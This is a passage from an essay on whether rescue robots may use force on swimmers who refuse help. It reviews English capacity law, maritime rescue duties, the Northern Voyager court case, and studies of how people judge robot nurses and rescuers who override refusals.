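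The advice on living wills, documents that refuse resuscitation in advance, is better justified. If someone collapses in the water and needs resuscitation, lifesavers should start at once, without searching the person's wallet for a document. Paramedics or doctors can look into it later. The reasoning seems to be that doctors can stop a resuscitation that should not have begun, but nobody can make up for minutes lost in a search. A spoken refusal takes no time to find, so the advice supports rescuing an unconscious swimmer less well if the rescuer heard her refuse ten minutes earlier than if he knows nothing of her wishes.

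Most of what the Federation says about the limits of a lifesaver's duty concerns danger to the lifesaver. It holds that nobody may blame a person who declines to risk his life, and that one who takes the risk is a hero. An uncrewed robot puts no rescuer's life at stake, so this limit would rarely excuse its operator. The operator would still face the first question, on which the policy offers the least help. The Federation concludes that different beliefs about many of these ethical questions "cannot be formalised as rules, by any committee". Lifeguards can perhaps work without such rules, but a robot's designers cannot, because even a program that refers every refusal to a person needs a rule for recognising a refusal.

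### Force and mental capacity in England and Wales

English law is more definite. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* opens with principles that protect refusals. Anyone dealing with a person must assume that she has capacity unless it is established that she lacks it. They may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help her decide have failed. A lifeguard therefore can't conclude that someone lacks capacity merely because she is swimming in a storm, but he can take it as a reason to ask her some questions.

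Feinberg's presumption about strangers in danger is the opposite of the Act's, and the difference matters for the swimmer who rejects the forecast. Under the Act, she lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to decide. Optimism about the wind is not an impairment, so her refusal stands even though she has the facts wrong.

The Act also requires courts to decide whether someone lacked capacity on the balance of probabilities, however much was at stake. This sets the threshold in the earlier inequality at 50%, although capacity is narrower than voluntariness. A rescuer may not demand more certainty that someone is competent just because he thinks wrongly leaving them would be worse than wrongly rescuing them.

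If the swimmer lacks capacity, as the one confused by cold may, the rescuer can rely on section 5 of the Act. He must take reasonable steps to establish whether she lacks capacity, and reasonably believe both that she does and that his action is in her best interests. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* say that someone who meets these conditions is protected from lawsuits for battery or false imprisonment and from prosecution for assault. *The Mental Capacity Act 2005 and its potential impact* (Owino, 2018) states that the section codifies an older common-law defence of necessity.

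Section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets two further conditions for restraint. The rescuer must reasonably believe that it is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and it must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. The official notes on this section give the example of pulling someone away from a road, which is similar to pulling someone out of the sea. Kent County Council's *Guidance on restraint*, citing the Act's code of practice, limits restraint to the minimum force for the shortest possible time.

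The Act also tells the rescuer to consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the purpose *as effectively*. Standing by is less restrictive than force, but it would leave the swimmer in more danger, so if her confusion is real, the lifeguard has a good case for pulling her out.

The definition of restraint covers using or threatening force against someone who resists, and also any restriction of her liberty of movement, whether or not she resists. A robot that keeps cutting across the swimmer's path to turn her towards the beach is therefore restraining her, even if it never touches her, but a robot that just floats a few metres away is not. The simulated robot that blocked a human near the lava would also have been restraining her.

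A person's lack of capacity also doesn't excuse everything a rescuer does. *ZH v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2013) concerned a severely autistic boy of 16 who had become fixated on the water at a public swimming pool. When police officers approached and touched him, he jumped in fully clothed. They pulled him out and restrained him in handcuffs and leg straps. The Court of Appeal upheld an award of damages against the police, largely because the officers had not consulted the carers who were with him and knew how he would react. A rescuer at sea has less time and usually nobody to consult, but if a swimmer's husband calls from the beach that she swims there every winter, the robot's operator should probably listen to him.

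If the swimmer refuses rescue and then loses consciousness, the Act gives her refusal little formal protection. It allows adults to refuse treatment in advance, but a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. These provisions also concern treatment by health care providers, and a lifeguard pulling someone into a boat probably isn't one. Her words still matter as evidence, because anyone judging her best interests must consider her past wishes, but a vague refusal will carry little weight.

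The Act gives the rescuer no protection at all if the swimmer has capacity. Taking hold of her is then a battery unless he can find some other justification. (Police have a separate power under mental health law to remove a person who appears to be mentally disordered and in immediate need of care, which could matter for the swimmer who wants to die.)

### Does a refusal end the duty to help?

English law puts no general duty on bystanders to rescue strangers, so a passer-by who respects a refusal faces little legal risk. In much of continental Europe, a passer-by might seem to risk prosecution for leaving the person and a claim for assault for rescuing them against their will.

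Section 323c of Germany's Criminal Code provides for a fine or up to a year in prison for anyone who fails to help in an accident or emergency when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them. In July 2019, the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittals of two doctors who had supported patients' suicides and had not tried to save them once they were unconscious. The court held that the women had exercised their right to self-determination, that the doctors knew this, and that the law did not require a rescue against the women's will.

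The ruling goes further than many lifeguards would, because it covers people who were certain to die and could no longer repeat their refusal. But it depends on the doctors having had good grounds for believing that the women's decisions were free and settled. A rescuer who has exchanged two shouted sentences with a stranger knows very little, and would be unwise to rely on the same defence if he left. He would do better to stand by with a float, which is a form of help.

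The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to require ships' masters to assist anyone in danger of being lost at sea, as far as they can without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. The Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS) requires a master who learns of people in distress to go to them as fast as possible. The duty ends if the people in distress, the rescue service or another master who has reached them tells the master that help is no longer necessary.

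So the people in the water can end the duty, but only by saying that they don't *need* help. The informed swimmer could perhaps say so truthfully, on the grounds that she isn't in distress. A swimmer who wants to die can say only that she doesn't *want* help, and neither convention provides for that. Both conventions require the master to assist her, but he has arguably done so if he stops nearby, lowers a boat and waits. It would take a further argument to show that the duty to assist her also gives him the power to grab her.

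### The captain of the *Northern Voyager*

A US court accepted such an argument. On 2 November 1997, the *Northern Voyager*, a 144-foot fishing vessel, lost its starboard rudder off Gloucester, Massachusetts, and began to flood through the stern in swells of six to eight feet. Its captain, David Haggerty, radioed the Coast Guard for pumps. A Coast Guard boat took off eight of the crew. Haggerty, his mate and the engineer stayed, and two Coast Guardsmen came aboard with extra pumps, which slowed the flooding but didn't stop it.

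The ship began to lean to port. Its only access door was on the starboard side, which was rising away from the water, and the officer in charge feared that it would capsize without warning and trap everyone aboard. He ordered the last three men off. Haggerty objected and wanted to discuss other ways to save the ship. By Haggerty's account, a Coast Guardsman replied that they would "subdue [him] physically" if he did not cooperate. The men left at 10:27, and the ship capsized at 11:22.

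In the litigation, the ship's owner, its insurers and a shipyard blamed the Coast Guard for the loss. Judge Campbell (2003), writing for the majority of the First Circuit Court of Appeals in *Thames Shipyard & Repair Co. v. United States*, had to decide whether a legal immunity for officials' policy judgments covered the evacuation. That immunity would not protect officers who had exceeded their authority, so he also had to decide whether Coast Guard officers may force an unwilling captain off his ship. He found no earlier federal case on the question. A statute lets the Coast Guard "perform any and all acts necessary to rescue and aid persons", and Campbell reasoned that Congress had probably meant to give it the power that state safety officials commonly have to rescue people against their will in life-threatening circumstances.

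He limited the power to life-threatening emergencies. A forced evacuation is a seizure of the person under the Fourth Amendment, so officers need an objectively reasonable belief that there is a true emergency and an immediate need for help. The power is also discretionary, so the Coast Guard may leave a captain aboard. The plaintiffs wanted compensation for a ship, and Haggerty was not suing over what the officers had done to him, so the case is an indirect precedent for a swimmer who objects to force against her own body.

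Campbell lists human safety, property, autonomy and the allocation of resources as values that the officers had to balance, and calls them incommensurable. His point about resources is that if the officers had left the three men aboard and the ship had then capsized, the rescue would have needed more resources and been more dangerous, perhaps risking the lives of Coast Guard personnel. This argument against standing by isn't paternalistic, because it appeals to the rescuers' safety. Most of it doesn't apply when an uncrewed robot is waiting beside the swimmer.

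Judge Torruella (2003) dissented from this part of the judgment. He noted that the Coast Guard carried out more than 39,000 rescue interventions a year and had apparently never claimed such a power before. State officials who can force people from their homes do so under legislation that specifically allows it, and the law of salvage has long let a captain refuse help for his ship. Torruella also thought it unwise to let the least knowledgeable person in an emergency command the most knowledgeable, and he observed that the ship had stayed upright for 55 minutes after the evacuation.

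Torruella's reading of the statute seems more convincing, because "any and all acts" is weak support for a power to seize people. His strongest practical point is that a captain knows his ship far better than any visiting officer. That applies less well to the swimmer, who knows her own stamina but not necessarily the weather or how cold water is affecting her judgement. The right to refuse salvage is also mainly a right over property, and Campbell cites cases suggesting that it may not hold when lives are in imminent danger. The officers couldn't have known about the 55 minutes. Torruella quotes Mill in a footnote on the individual's sovereignty over his own body, but only to say that he isn't relying on Mill.

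The shipowner's lawyer, Michael Rauworth, told Professional Mariner that some people in trouble might now avoid calling the Coast Guard for fear it would interfere. He had lost that part of the case and had no evidence for the prediction, though the worry is reasonable. In routine cases, the U.S. Coast Guard Auxiliary's *SAR Policy* allows a person who has asked for help to refuse "to a limited extent" what a volunteer offers, but the Coast Guard's mission coordinator may then decide to intervene.

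All three judges agreed that the claim involving Michael Goodridge should go to trial. Goodridge, a commercial diver, had been on his way to the *Northern Voyager* with the equipment to plug the leak. The Coast Guard told him to keep the radio frequency clear and never told Haggerty that Goodridge was coming. Campbell held that a rescuer may not negligently prevent someone else from giving necessary aid. This matters when a swimmer refuses only the robot. If the robot's operator announces that she is handling the rescue, and a lifeguard who was about to launch stays on the beach, the operator may have kept away the only rescuer the swimmer would have accepted.

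### Ships without crews

The rules about the sea are written for ships with people aboard. *Naval robots and rescue* (Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard, 2017) considers how they apply to uncrewed ships in war. After each engagement, the Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to take "all possible measures" to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. If the only vessel near enough is uncrewed and was not built for rescue, no measures may be possible, and the sailors could drown without the navy having broken any rule.

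Sparrow and colleagues hold that designers have a moral obligation to give uncrewed vessels above a certain size at least some capacity to assist in rescues. One objection is that an uncrewed ship is a weapon, like a torpedo, and torpedoes aren't expected to pick up survivors. Sparrow and colleagues answer that a torpedo destroys itself, whereas many uncrewed ships will still be there after the attack and can already carry out complicated tasks. Another objection is that the duty to rescue belongs to the warring parties, who may meet it with whatever equipment they like. Sparrow and colleagues reply that if human beings have the duty and increasingly fight through machines, they will be unable to fulfil it unless the machines can help. They also suggest that duties at sea attach in practice to vessels, since one sailor can do little without the rest of the crew, and that some uncrewed craft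 may count as vessels, though their conclusion doesn't depend on this.

The people behind an uncrewed ship therefore keep the duty to rescue, which doesn't quite pass to the ship itself. They also acquire a new duty to build the ship so that they can carry out rescues. The usual excuse for not attempting a rescue is weaker too, because the attempt would risk equipment and military capability but no crew.

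This has little bearing on refusals, since the sailors in question are hoping for rescue. But two of the three capabilities that Sparrow and colleagues propose leave the person in the water a choice. The ship could report her position to others or release a life raft. Only the third, taking people aboard, could override a refusal, and they doubt that it is feasible yet. They add that the ship might take people aboard as prisoners of war, which many would no doubt refuse if they could. The justification would be military, not the prisoner's own good.

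The International Maritime Organization's working group on autonomous ships agreed that each ship should have a human master, who need not be on board. The duty to assist therefore still falls on a person. However, the agreement was meant for cargo ships, which are very different from a beach patrol's two-metre rescue robot.

### What a robot's operator could order today

Suppose an operator on shore controls the robot for a lifeguard service in England and can see and hear the swimmer through it. The operator may send it to warn the swimmer, offer a float and wait nearby, as long as it doesn't confine her. The operator may also order it to pull out the swimmer who has lost consciousness and, after taking reasonable steps to check her capacity, the one who is confused by cold. The operator has no clear authority to use force on the informed swimmer, or on the one who has heard the forecast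 and doesn't believe it. The same is true of the swimmer who objects only to the machine, even if no lifeguard can reach her in time, because the lack of another rescuer doesn't take away a competent person's capacity. For the swimmer who wants to die, the operator has to judge capacity first, usually with very little information.

A Coast Guard officer in Massachusetts has more power to intervene. *Thames Shipyard* suggests that if a reasonable officer would conclude that the swimmer's life was in danger and she needed immediate help, he could order the robot to bring her in, whatever her state of mind. The court gave no figure for how much danger is enough, but a 30% risk of death would be hard to dismiss. A private company in the same waters could not safely assume it has the same power, since Campbell distinguishes the Coast Guard from private rescuers.

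In both cases, a human gives the order. The rules are harder to apply if a robot uses force without a human operator, because none of them was written with that in mind. Section 5 protects "a person" who reasonably believes, *when doing the act*, that someone lacks capacity. The robot isn't a person, and although its programmers are, they formed their beliefs a year earlier and about swimmers in general, not the one refusing rescue. The American test might adapt more easily, since a court could ask what a reasonable officer would have concluded from the robot's sensor data, but the cases behind it concern officers who were there and made a judgement.

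An order given in advance falls somewhere in between. The operator might speak to the swimmer, judge her competent, and tell the robot to stand by and pull her out if she stops making sense. The storm then cuts the radio link. Twenty minutes later, the swimmer's answers become confused, and the robot takes hold of her while she struggles. The operator had a reasonable belief about what should happen if the swimmer became confused, but no belief about the swimmer's capacity at the moment of rescue, because the operator couldn't see her. Whether that would satisfy section 5 is an open question, though the section's wording suggests it would not.

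## Does it matter that the rescuer is a robot?

Nobody wrote the law on forced rescue with robots in mind, but that doesn't show that a robot's rescue is morally different from a lifeguard's. If a robot and a lifeguard have the same strength, the same information about a swimmer and the same estimates of her risk, any moral difference between their rescues must come from the fact that one of them is a machine. It might matter that the robot has no life to lose, that it follows a policy someone chose long before the rescue, or that machines should never coerce people.

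### No life at risk

A robot's operator isn't in danger herself, so she has a stronger duty to attempt a rescue than a lifeguard facing the same sea. That doesn't necessarily give her more reason to ignore a refusal.

The moral weight of a refusal doesn't depend on how burdensome or dangerous the rescue would be for the rescuer. A surgeon who could operate with no burden or danger to himself would still need his patient's agreement. A robot's operator may have to send it out in weather that would keep a lifeguard ashore, and to keep offering help for as long as the swimmer is in danger, but this doesn't give her permission to use force.

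If anything, the case for force is weaker when the rescuer is a robot. Judge Campbell's point in the *Northern Voyager* case about the danger to rescuers doesn't apply to a robot that can float beside a swimmer for hours, so waiting endangers only the swimmer.

A robot standing by one swimmer may take longer to reach another. Suppose it is the only one on the beach, and there is a 10% chance that a second swimmer will need it in the next hour. If the longer trip raises the second swimmer's risk of death by 20 percentage points, then an hour of standing by adds 2 points to a stranger's risk. This is a non-paternalistic reason to pull the first swimmer out early. But the robot can leave her when the second swimmer calls, and she then loses only the standby protection she had turned down. The longer trip still adds risk, but 2 points seems far too little to justify seizing someone, and the lifeguard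 service could reduce that risk by buying another robot.

Danger also restrains human rescuers. A struggling swimmer can drag a lifeguard under, so for his own safety he has reason to talk to her first and to let go if she fights. A robot can't drown, and it might keep pulling until it injured her. Its designers would have to build in a limit that most lifeguards would observe to protect themselves.

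### One policy for thousands of swimmers

A robot's designers decide, perhaps a year in advance, how every copy of it will treat every swimmer it meets. Their decision to permit force is therefore more like a regulation than like a lifeguard's impulse to use force on one person.

The change of scale makes the consequences much more predictable. Imagine that 1,000 informed swimmers refuse rescue, each with the risks from the original case. About 80 of them will die if the robots stand by, and about 20 if the robots use force. Force therefore saves about 60 lives but requires seizing 1,000 people, or roughly 17 for each life saved. A lifeguard who stands by can reasonably hope that the swimmer will be fine. A designer choosing a policy for all 1,000 can be nearly certain that standing by will let people die whom force would have saved, and that using force will mean dragging ashore about 920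 people who would have survived without it.

Someone who favours force can point out that governments routinely accept such trades, as with seat belt laws. A published policy also has advantages over a lifeguard's judgement. It treats people the same way regardless of their age or manners, and a sign at the beach can announce it, so anyone who objects can swim elsewhere.

The comparison with seat belts isn't very close, though. A driver who ignores the law risks a fine, but nobody physically forces her to wear the belt. Voters can also replace the legislature that passed the law, whereas a company might change what its robots do to swimmers in an overnight software update. The worry that hard paternalism stunts people's capacity to choose becomes serious when a whole fleet of robots overrides every refusal.

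Lifeguards misjudge people in different ways, while robots running the same program all make the same mistakes. If the program treats slurred speech as a sign of confusion, the robots could seize swimmers with speech impediments on every beach where they operate. However, engineers who discover the fault can correct it in every robot at once, which nobody can do with lifeguards.

Lifeguards follow policies too. The International Life Saving Federation has a default, and employers train people to apply it, so the difference between lifeguards and robots is one of degree. But a lifeguard can depart from his training when he meets someone it didn't prepare him for, while a robot can do so only if its designers have given it a way to. The argument from scale supports publishing the policy, testing it and giving a public body some control over it. It doesn't settle whether robots should use force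 or stand by, because people will predictably be seized against their will under one policy and die under the other, and both harms are equally hard to ignore.

### Who may coerce a person?

Perhaps a swimmer could owe it to a lifeguard, but not to a machine, to accept being pulled out of the water. On this view, coercing a person requires *standing*, a position from which one may demand that she comply. A parent has it towards a small child, and a police officer has some towards a man about to jump from a bridge. One plausible condition for standing is that whoever uses force must be able to give reasons, listen to an answer and take the blame if he was wrong. Ho's claim that a human helper can have a reason to assist that a robot lacks fits this view.

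Some people who may one day live with such machines share this thought. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about a story in which a robot nurse forces medicine on an unwilling patient. Many were so disturbed by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When asked how they would feel about a human nurse, some thought a human would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Many others found a human less frightening, because the patient could ask for her reasons or appeal to her empathy. A 73-year-old woman said a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. Two-thirds of the residents held the doctor or the programmer responsible, and many who weren't sure whom to blame still insisted that it wasn't the robot.

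One objection is that devices don't need standing. When a locked medicine cabinet stops someone from taking pills, we ask whether the person who locked it had the authority to do so, not whether the cabinet did. Likewise, if an operator may pull a confused swimmer in with a boathook, she may presumably do it with a robot.

This seems right when the operator gives the order. It is less convincing when the robot acts without a human operator, because then nobody has judged whether this particular swimmer should come out of the water. The designers can explain only why they adopted a policy. The robot's recordings of the conversation may well be a better explanation than a lifeguard's memory, but they help her only afterwards. While she is in the water, she needs a rescuer that her answers can persuade, and a robot can be one only if its program gives those answers some weight.

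Standing also matters only where the refusal has authority. A dog has no standing to coerce anyone, but it doesn't wrong an unconscious man by dragging him out of a river. The argument therefore gives no reason to leave the unconscious swimmer in the sea, or the one confused by the cold. It applies to the informed swimmer, and perhaps to the one who wants to die. Even a hard paternalist who thinks someone may force them out could reasonably want a person to make that decision, but that concern is about who answers for the robot, not about the robot's nature.

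### Telling a machine to go and refusing to be touched

When a swimmer shouts "Leave me alone" at a robot, she may be commanding the machine to go away. She may also be refusing consent, telling whoever is behind the machine that they may not take hold of her. Research on disobedient machines is mainly about commands.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine that always does what it is told would be unsafe and not very useful. They want machines that sometimes decline, give reasons for declining, and in certain cases let the user overrule them. Their proposed machine checks whether a request is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it violates a legal, ethical or social norm, and finally whether it would disrupt more important work. The reason for declining determines whether the user gets the last word:

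| Why the machine declines | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot do the task | A robot must make a sandwich, but there is no food | No |
| Danger to the user | A blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go, and a driver is running the red light | Yes |
| Danger to others | An industrial robot's task would endanger nearby workers | No |
| Danger to the machine | A passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road | In an emergency |
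| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | A user wants help with phishing emails | Yes |
| Inefficient | Another robot is due to clean up the spill | In an emergency |

The guide dog is hard to place in this table. Slavkovik and colleagues also write that a user should have no choice when obeying her would directly cause serious harm, and they give the guide dog as an example. Mill's reasoning is the most likely way to reconcile the two statements. The owner hasn't noticed the car, so she hasn't accepted the risk of being hit. In another of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a surgeon insists on a risky technique after a medical robot has objected, so he knows the risk.

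Slavkovik and colleagues describe a "clash of autonomy" in which a man tells his household robot to bring him a beer and the robot declines because he is an alcoholic. They think it would be more acceptable for him to reject this decision than for someone to insist on help with phishing emails. They would therefore give the drinker a good deal of say over the robot, even though the beer is bad for him. If the swimmer counted as the robot's user, her command to go away would get similar treatment. The robot could object that leaving would endanger her, and she could insist.

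The lifeguard service owns the robot and its operator gives the orders, so the swimmer isn't the robot's user. Robohub polled readers about care robots that serve an alcoholic who wants a drink or an over-eater who wants junk food. Who owned the robot made a significant difference to the 325 responses. That makes sense for commands, because a man who has bought a robot has a claim to its services that he lacks if a hospital has lent it to him. The swimmer has no such claim, so her command to go away has little or no authority.

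Her refusal to be touched is different, because it has nothing to do with who owns the robot. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A command to a machine has authority because of the speaker's relation to the machine, for example as its owner or operator.
2. The swimmer has no such relation to the rescue robot, so it may disobey her command to leave.
3. A refusal to be touched has authority because of the speaker's relation to her own body.
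4. She has that relation whoever owns or operates the robot.
5. So the robot's right to disobey her command does not give it a right to take hold of her.

The alcoholic's case shows the same thing. The robot may decline to fetch his beer even though he owns the robot. But its right to decline does not justify gripping his wrist if he gets up and fetches the bottle himself.

The difference also limits what an operator can authorise. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that a user who wants to overrule a machine on safety grounds must show that she has the authority to do so and accept liability for what happens. An operator who overrules a robot and orders it to seize the swimmer could do both. The operator would then owe damages if the robot broke the swimmer's arm, but the swimmer still wouldn't have consented. Slavkovik and colleagues don't discuss this kind of case because their subject is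 commands, and their table has no row for a bystander who gives no orders but objects to what the robot is about to do to her.

A robot on standby disobeys the command and respects the refusal. *When Robots Say No*, a 2025 benchmark for robots that decline unsafe instructions, describes a supervisor who tells a robot to lift a crate above its rated capacity. People rate what the robot does next. It can lift the crate, decline and express concern, or decline and offer to fetch a dolly. A rescue robot that stays ten metres away and offers a float responds in roughly the same way as the robot that offers a dolly. Both decline the instruction and propose an alternative that meets part of its purpose.

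A frightened swimmer doesn't sort her words into commands and refusals of consent, but the robot can ask whether it may wait nearby and whether it may pull her out if she goes under. If there is no time to ask and she is still swimming well, it is safer to assume that she meant both a command and a refusal. If that is wrong, the robot can correct the mistake as long as it stays beside her.

Rescuers may sometimes touch people without their consent in an emergency, so another objection is that the distinction between disobeying a person and touching her doesn't matter. Rescuers may do this to a swimmer confused by cold, and hard paternalists would let them do it to others. But her condition or the size of the danger has to justify the touching, and designers who have shown only that a robot may disobey her haven't shown that either one does.

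### Experiments on forced treatment by human and robot nurses

The best evidence on how people judge a machine that overrides a refusal comes from experiments that Laakasuo and colleagues ran alongside their interviews. Participants read a story set in 2035 about a nurse called Lena, who is either a 35-year-old woman or an advanced robot. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses his medicine. The chief physician has told Lena that he must take it, but she knows, from experience or from the robot's database, that the drug isn't absolutely necessary. Lena then either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the physician and respects the patient's refusal.

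Each participant read one version and rated Lena's action on ten items, such as whether it was morally right, necessary or inhumane. Each participant's score is the average of the ten ratings, from 1 to 7. The two effect sizes in the table are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains after removing what the other factors explain. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

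| Participants | What else varied | Effect of forcing or respecting | How far that effect depended on whether Lena was a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a Finnish library | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 981 people online | Whether Lena was good at her job | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 403 people recruited through Finnish student unions | Whether colleagues liked her | 0.01, not significant | 0.10 |
| 267 visitors to a Helsinki library | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.10 | 0.03 |
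| 500 people online | Whether the physician was human or an AI | 0.17 | 0.06 |

In most of the experiments, people preferred the nurse who respected the refusal. They also judged forced medication more harshly when a robot did it. The robot scored 0.97 points lower than the human for forcing the patient in the first experiment, and between 0.56 and 0.70 lower in the experiments on competence and on the patient's death. When the nurse respected the refusal, people generally judged the human and the robot about equally, so the harsher judgments of the robot were a reaction to its use of force rather than a general dislike of robot nurses.

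The preference for respecting the refusal did not hold when the human nurse was bad at her job. Participants scored her 0.35 points higher for obeying the physician than for disobeying him, and seem to have thought that an incompetent nurse shouldn't trust her own judgement. They showed no such preference for an incompetent robot. This is a little surprising, since it seems that a robot that constantly makes mistakes should also follow the doctor's orders, but less so if participants thought that such a robot should be kept even further from forcing medicine on anyone.

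The experiment in which some patients died most resembles a rescue. The deaths came the next day from a sudden illness that the story didn't connect to the medicine. People still gave the nurse lower marks when the patient died, whatever Lena had done, and they still rated forced medication worse when a robot did it than when a human did. A lifeguard service whose robot respects a refusal should expect at least as much criticism if the swimmer drowns, because the death would be obviously connected to the robot's decision.

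These scores don't show that people would want a robot to leave the swimmer in the water. Respecting the refusal is easy in the story because the drug isn't essential, whereas a robot that leaves the swimmer raises her risk of death by 28 percentage points. In an earlier survey, Vanderelst and Willems found that people's views of a care robot depended on how ill the patient was and on whether the robot repeated its request or used force. Respecting the patient also meant disobeying an order, so some participants may have been rewarding independence as well as respect for autonomy, as Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the gap may also come from the wording, because the human Lena "decides" what to do while the robot "calculates" that it is better, which could have made the robot seem colder.

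### When the machine lets someone die

The same research group has since studied decisions that end a life. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments, mostly about unconscious patients, with 5,837 participants. People approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human did. The gap persisted when the AI only recommended the withdrawal. It disappeared when the doctor kept life support on, and in cases of active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator when the patient demanded it.

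This fits the nursing experiments fairly well. People seem to hold a machine to a stricter standard than a human when it does something serious to a patient who hasn't agreed, but not when it carries out the patient's wishes. If the same is true at sea, people would judge a robot and a lifeguard alike for rescuing the unconscious swimmer, but would blame the robot more for leaving her. They might not blame it more for letting an informed swimmer carry on when she asked it to. That last step is speculative, because asking a doctor to end your life is different from accepting a risk of death, as the informed swimmer does.

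The two sets of studies differ on why the gap exists. In the nursing experiments, describing the robot as good at its job didn't remove the gap. In the 2025 experiments, Laakasuo and colleagues found that people's impressions of the AI doctor as incompetent, and of its decisions as hard to explain, each explained part of the gap. Perhaps a sentence of praise from colleagues does little to change what people assume about machines. If perceived incompetence is a large part of the explanation, the gap should shrink as machines improve. But better performance alone won't be enough if people object to the lack of an explanation. In that case, a robot that can report why it classified a swimmer as confused may be more acceptable than a slightly more accurate one that can't.

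### Boating accidents and stricter standards for robots

*Innocence over utilitarianism*, by Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, is more obviously connected to sea rescue, but its experiments tested whom people want a rescuer to save and did not test refusal. In the basic story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three end up in the water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the two who caused the accident.

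In the first experiment, 216 participants rated the decision on a seven-point scale. They scored the robot 1.01 points higher for saving the innocent fisherman than for saving the two drunk motorboaters, a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points and not statistically significant. Later experiments with 186 and 266 participants varied whether the robot was a drone or a human-looking android, and whether it could think for itself. Both its appearance and its described intelligence seemed to affect the judgements. Sundvall and colleagues also tested 446 participants with only one motorboater, so that the rescuer no longer had to choose between saving more people and saving the innocent one. Those participants showed no clear difference in how they judged human and robot rescuers.

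About 19,000 people also answered an open online survey for Finland's public broadcaster. The survey asked only about a robot rescuer. When the motorboaters were drunk, 72.5% gave rescuing the fisherman the highest score. When a motor failure had caused the crash, the average scores for rescuing him and rescuing the two motorboaters were almost equal, at 4.93 and 5.10. People apparently cared much more about who was to blame than about saving more people.

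This is only indirect evidence about refusals. It suggests that the public doesn't want a rescue robot simply to minimise deaths, so it may not want one to ignore a refusal just because force would lead to the fewest deaths. But some people might prefer to leave a swimmer who went into a storm on purpose because they blame her for the danger she is in, not because they respect her decision.

In the University of Helsinki's *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, Sundvall, one of the researchers, suggests that people judge robots more strictly because they may see a human's poor decision as an understandable incident and a robot's as a sign of a programming error. This is close to the argument from scale. An onlooker who sees a lifeguard drag a protesting woman ashore may think he panicked, but if a robot does it, the onlooker has reason to think every other robot of the same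 model would do it too.

### Care robots that press people to be safe

Few robots will ever pull anyone from the sea, but many may nag people about their health. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2017) reports on 21 focus groups in which 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK gave their views on this. The participants were older people, the relatives and friends who looked after them, and paid carers.

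They discussed four stories about people living at home with a robot. Marie, who is 78, has leg ulcers that will heal faster if she walks. Several times a day, the robot suggests that she go to the window with it. She ignores it because walking hurts and she is afraid of falling, but tells her nurse that she is moving around more. Louis doesn't want his family to program the robot to alert them when he falls. In these stories, the robot or the family pressures someone, but nobody physically restrains anyone.

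Participants favoured persuasion, negotiation and compromise. They tended to agree that autonomy often takes priority over the other values, except safety in certain cases. Draper and Sorell had argued for putting autonomy first, so participants partly disagreed with them. Participants also thought that the robot's role mattered, as did what its user would have agreed to before it arrived. A resident can discuss such terms when the robot arrives, but a swimmer usually can't unless the lifeguard service posts its policy at the beach or lets regular swimmers record their wishes in advance.

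*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) asked several groups about a robot that reminds a care-home resident to attend a therapy session. Every group agreed that if the resident refuses, the refusal should prevail over providing care. Every group except the residents also stressed that the robot should first try to motivate the person to go. Some caregivers thought that safety came first when a resident wanted to walk back to their room alone. The disagreement is mild, but it suggests that the views of lifeguards or onlookers are a poor substitute for those of swimmers.

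### What public judgement can settle

Surveys can show what people expect of a rescue robot, and some moral questions depend on those expectations. If nearly all swimmers say they would want a robot to pull them out once they lost consciousness, it is reasonable to presume consent from a swimmer who has said nothing. Public opinion is also relevant to how a lifeguard service should weigh wrongly leaving someone against wrongly using force, and it would be arrogant for a few engineers to decide that without asking anyone. Surveys can also help a service predict whether its robots will cause outrage, though responses to stories set in 2035 are an uncertain guide to how people would react to a real drowning.

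But a majority can't consent on behalf of the informed swimmer. Even if 90% of the public approved of dragging her ashore, she would still have refused, just as a patient's refusal of surgery still stands when his neighbours think he is being foolish. And if most people were uneasy about a robot taking hold of a swimmer confused by cold, that would hardly justify letting her drown when no lifeguard could reach her.

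The experiments also can't show whether people are right to judge robots more harshly. People might be noticing something that matters, such as that no one can explain the decision to the person it affects. Or the extra disapproval might be prejudice against machines, which would deserve no more weight than prejudice against foreign lifeguards. An experiment could help separate these explanations by comparing a robot that acts without a human operator with the same robot controlled by an operator who talks to the swimmer, explains the decision and listens to the reply. If the extra disapproval disappeared when there was an operator, the missing explanation would be the more likely cause. For the swimmer's case, the experiment should also vary how likely she is to die and include standby as an option, since neither the nursing nor the boating stories let the rescuer wait beside a person who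 has refused.

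## Can a robot tell whether a refusal is competent?

According to most accounts and English law, whether a refusal is binding depends on the swimmer's state of mind. A robot that respects competent refusals and overrides the rest has to tell them apart within minutes, in rough water. Doctors have a test for competence, but they normally apply it in a hospital or a consulting room.

### Four abilities

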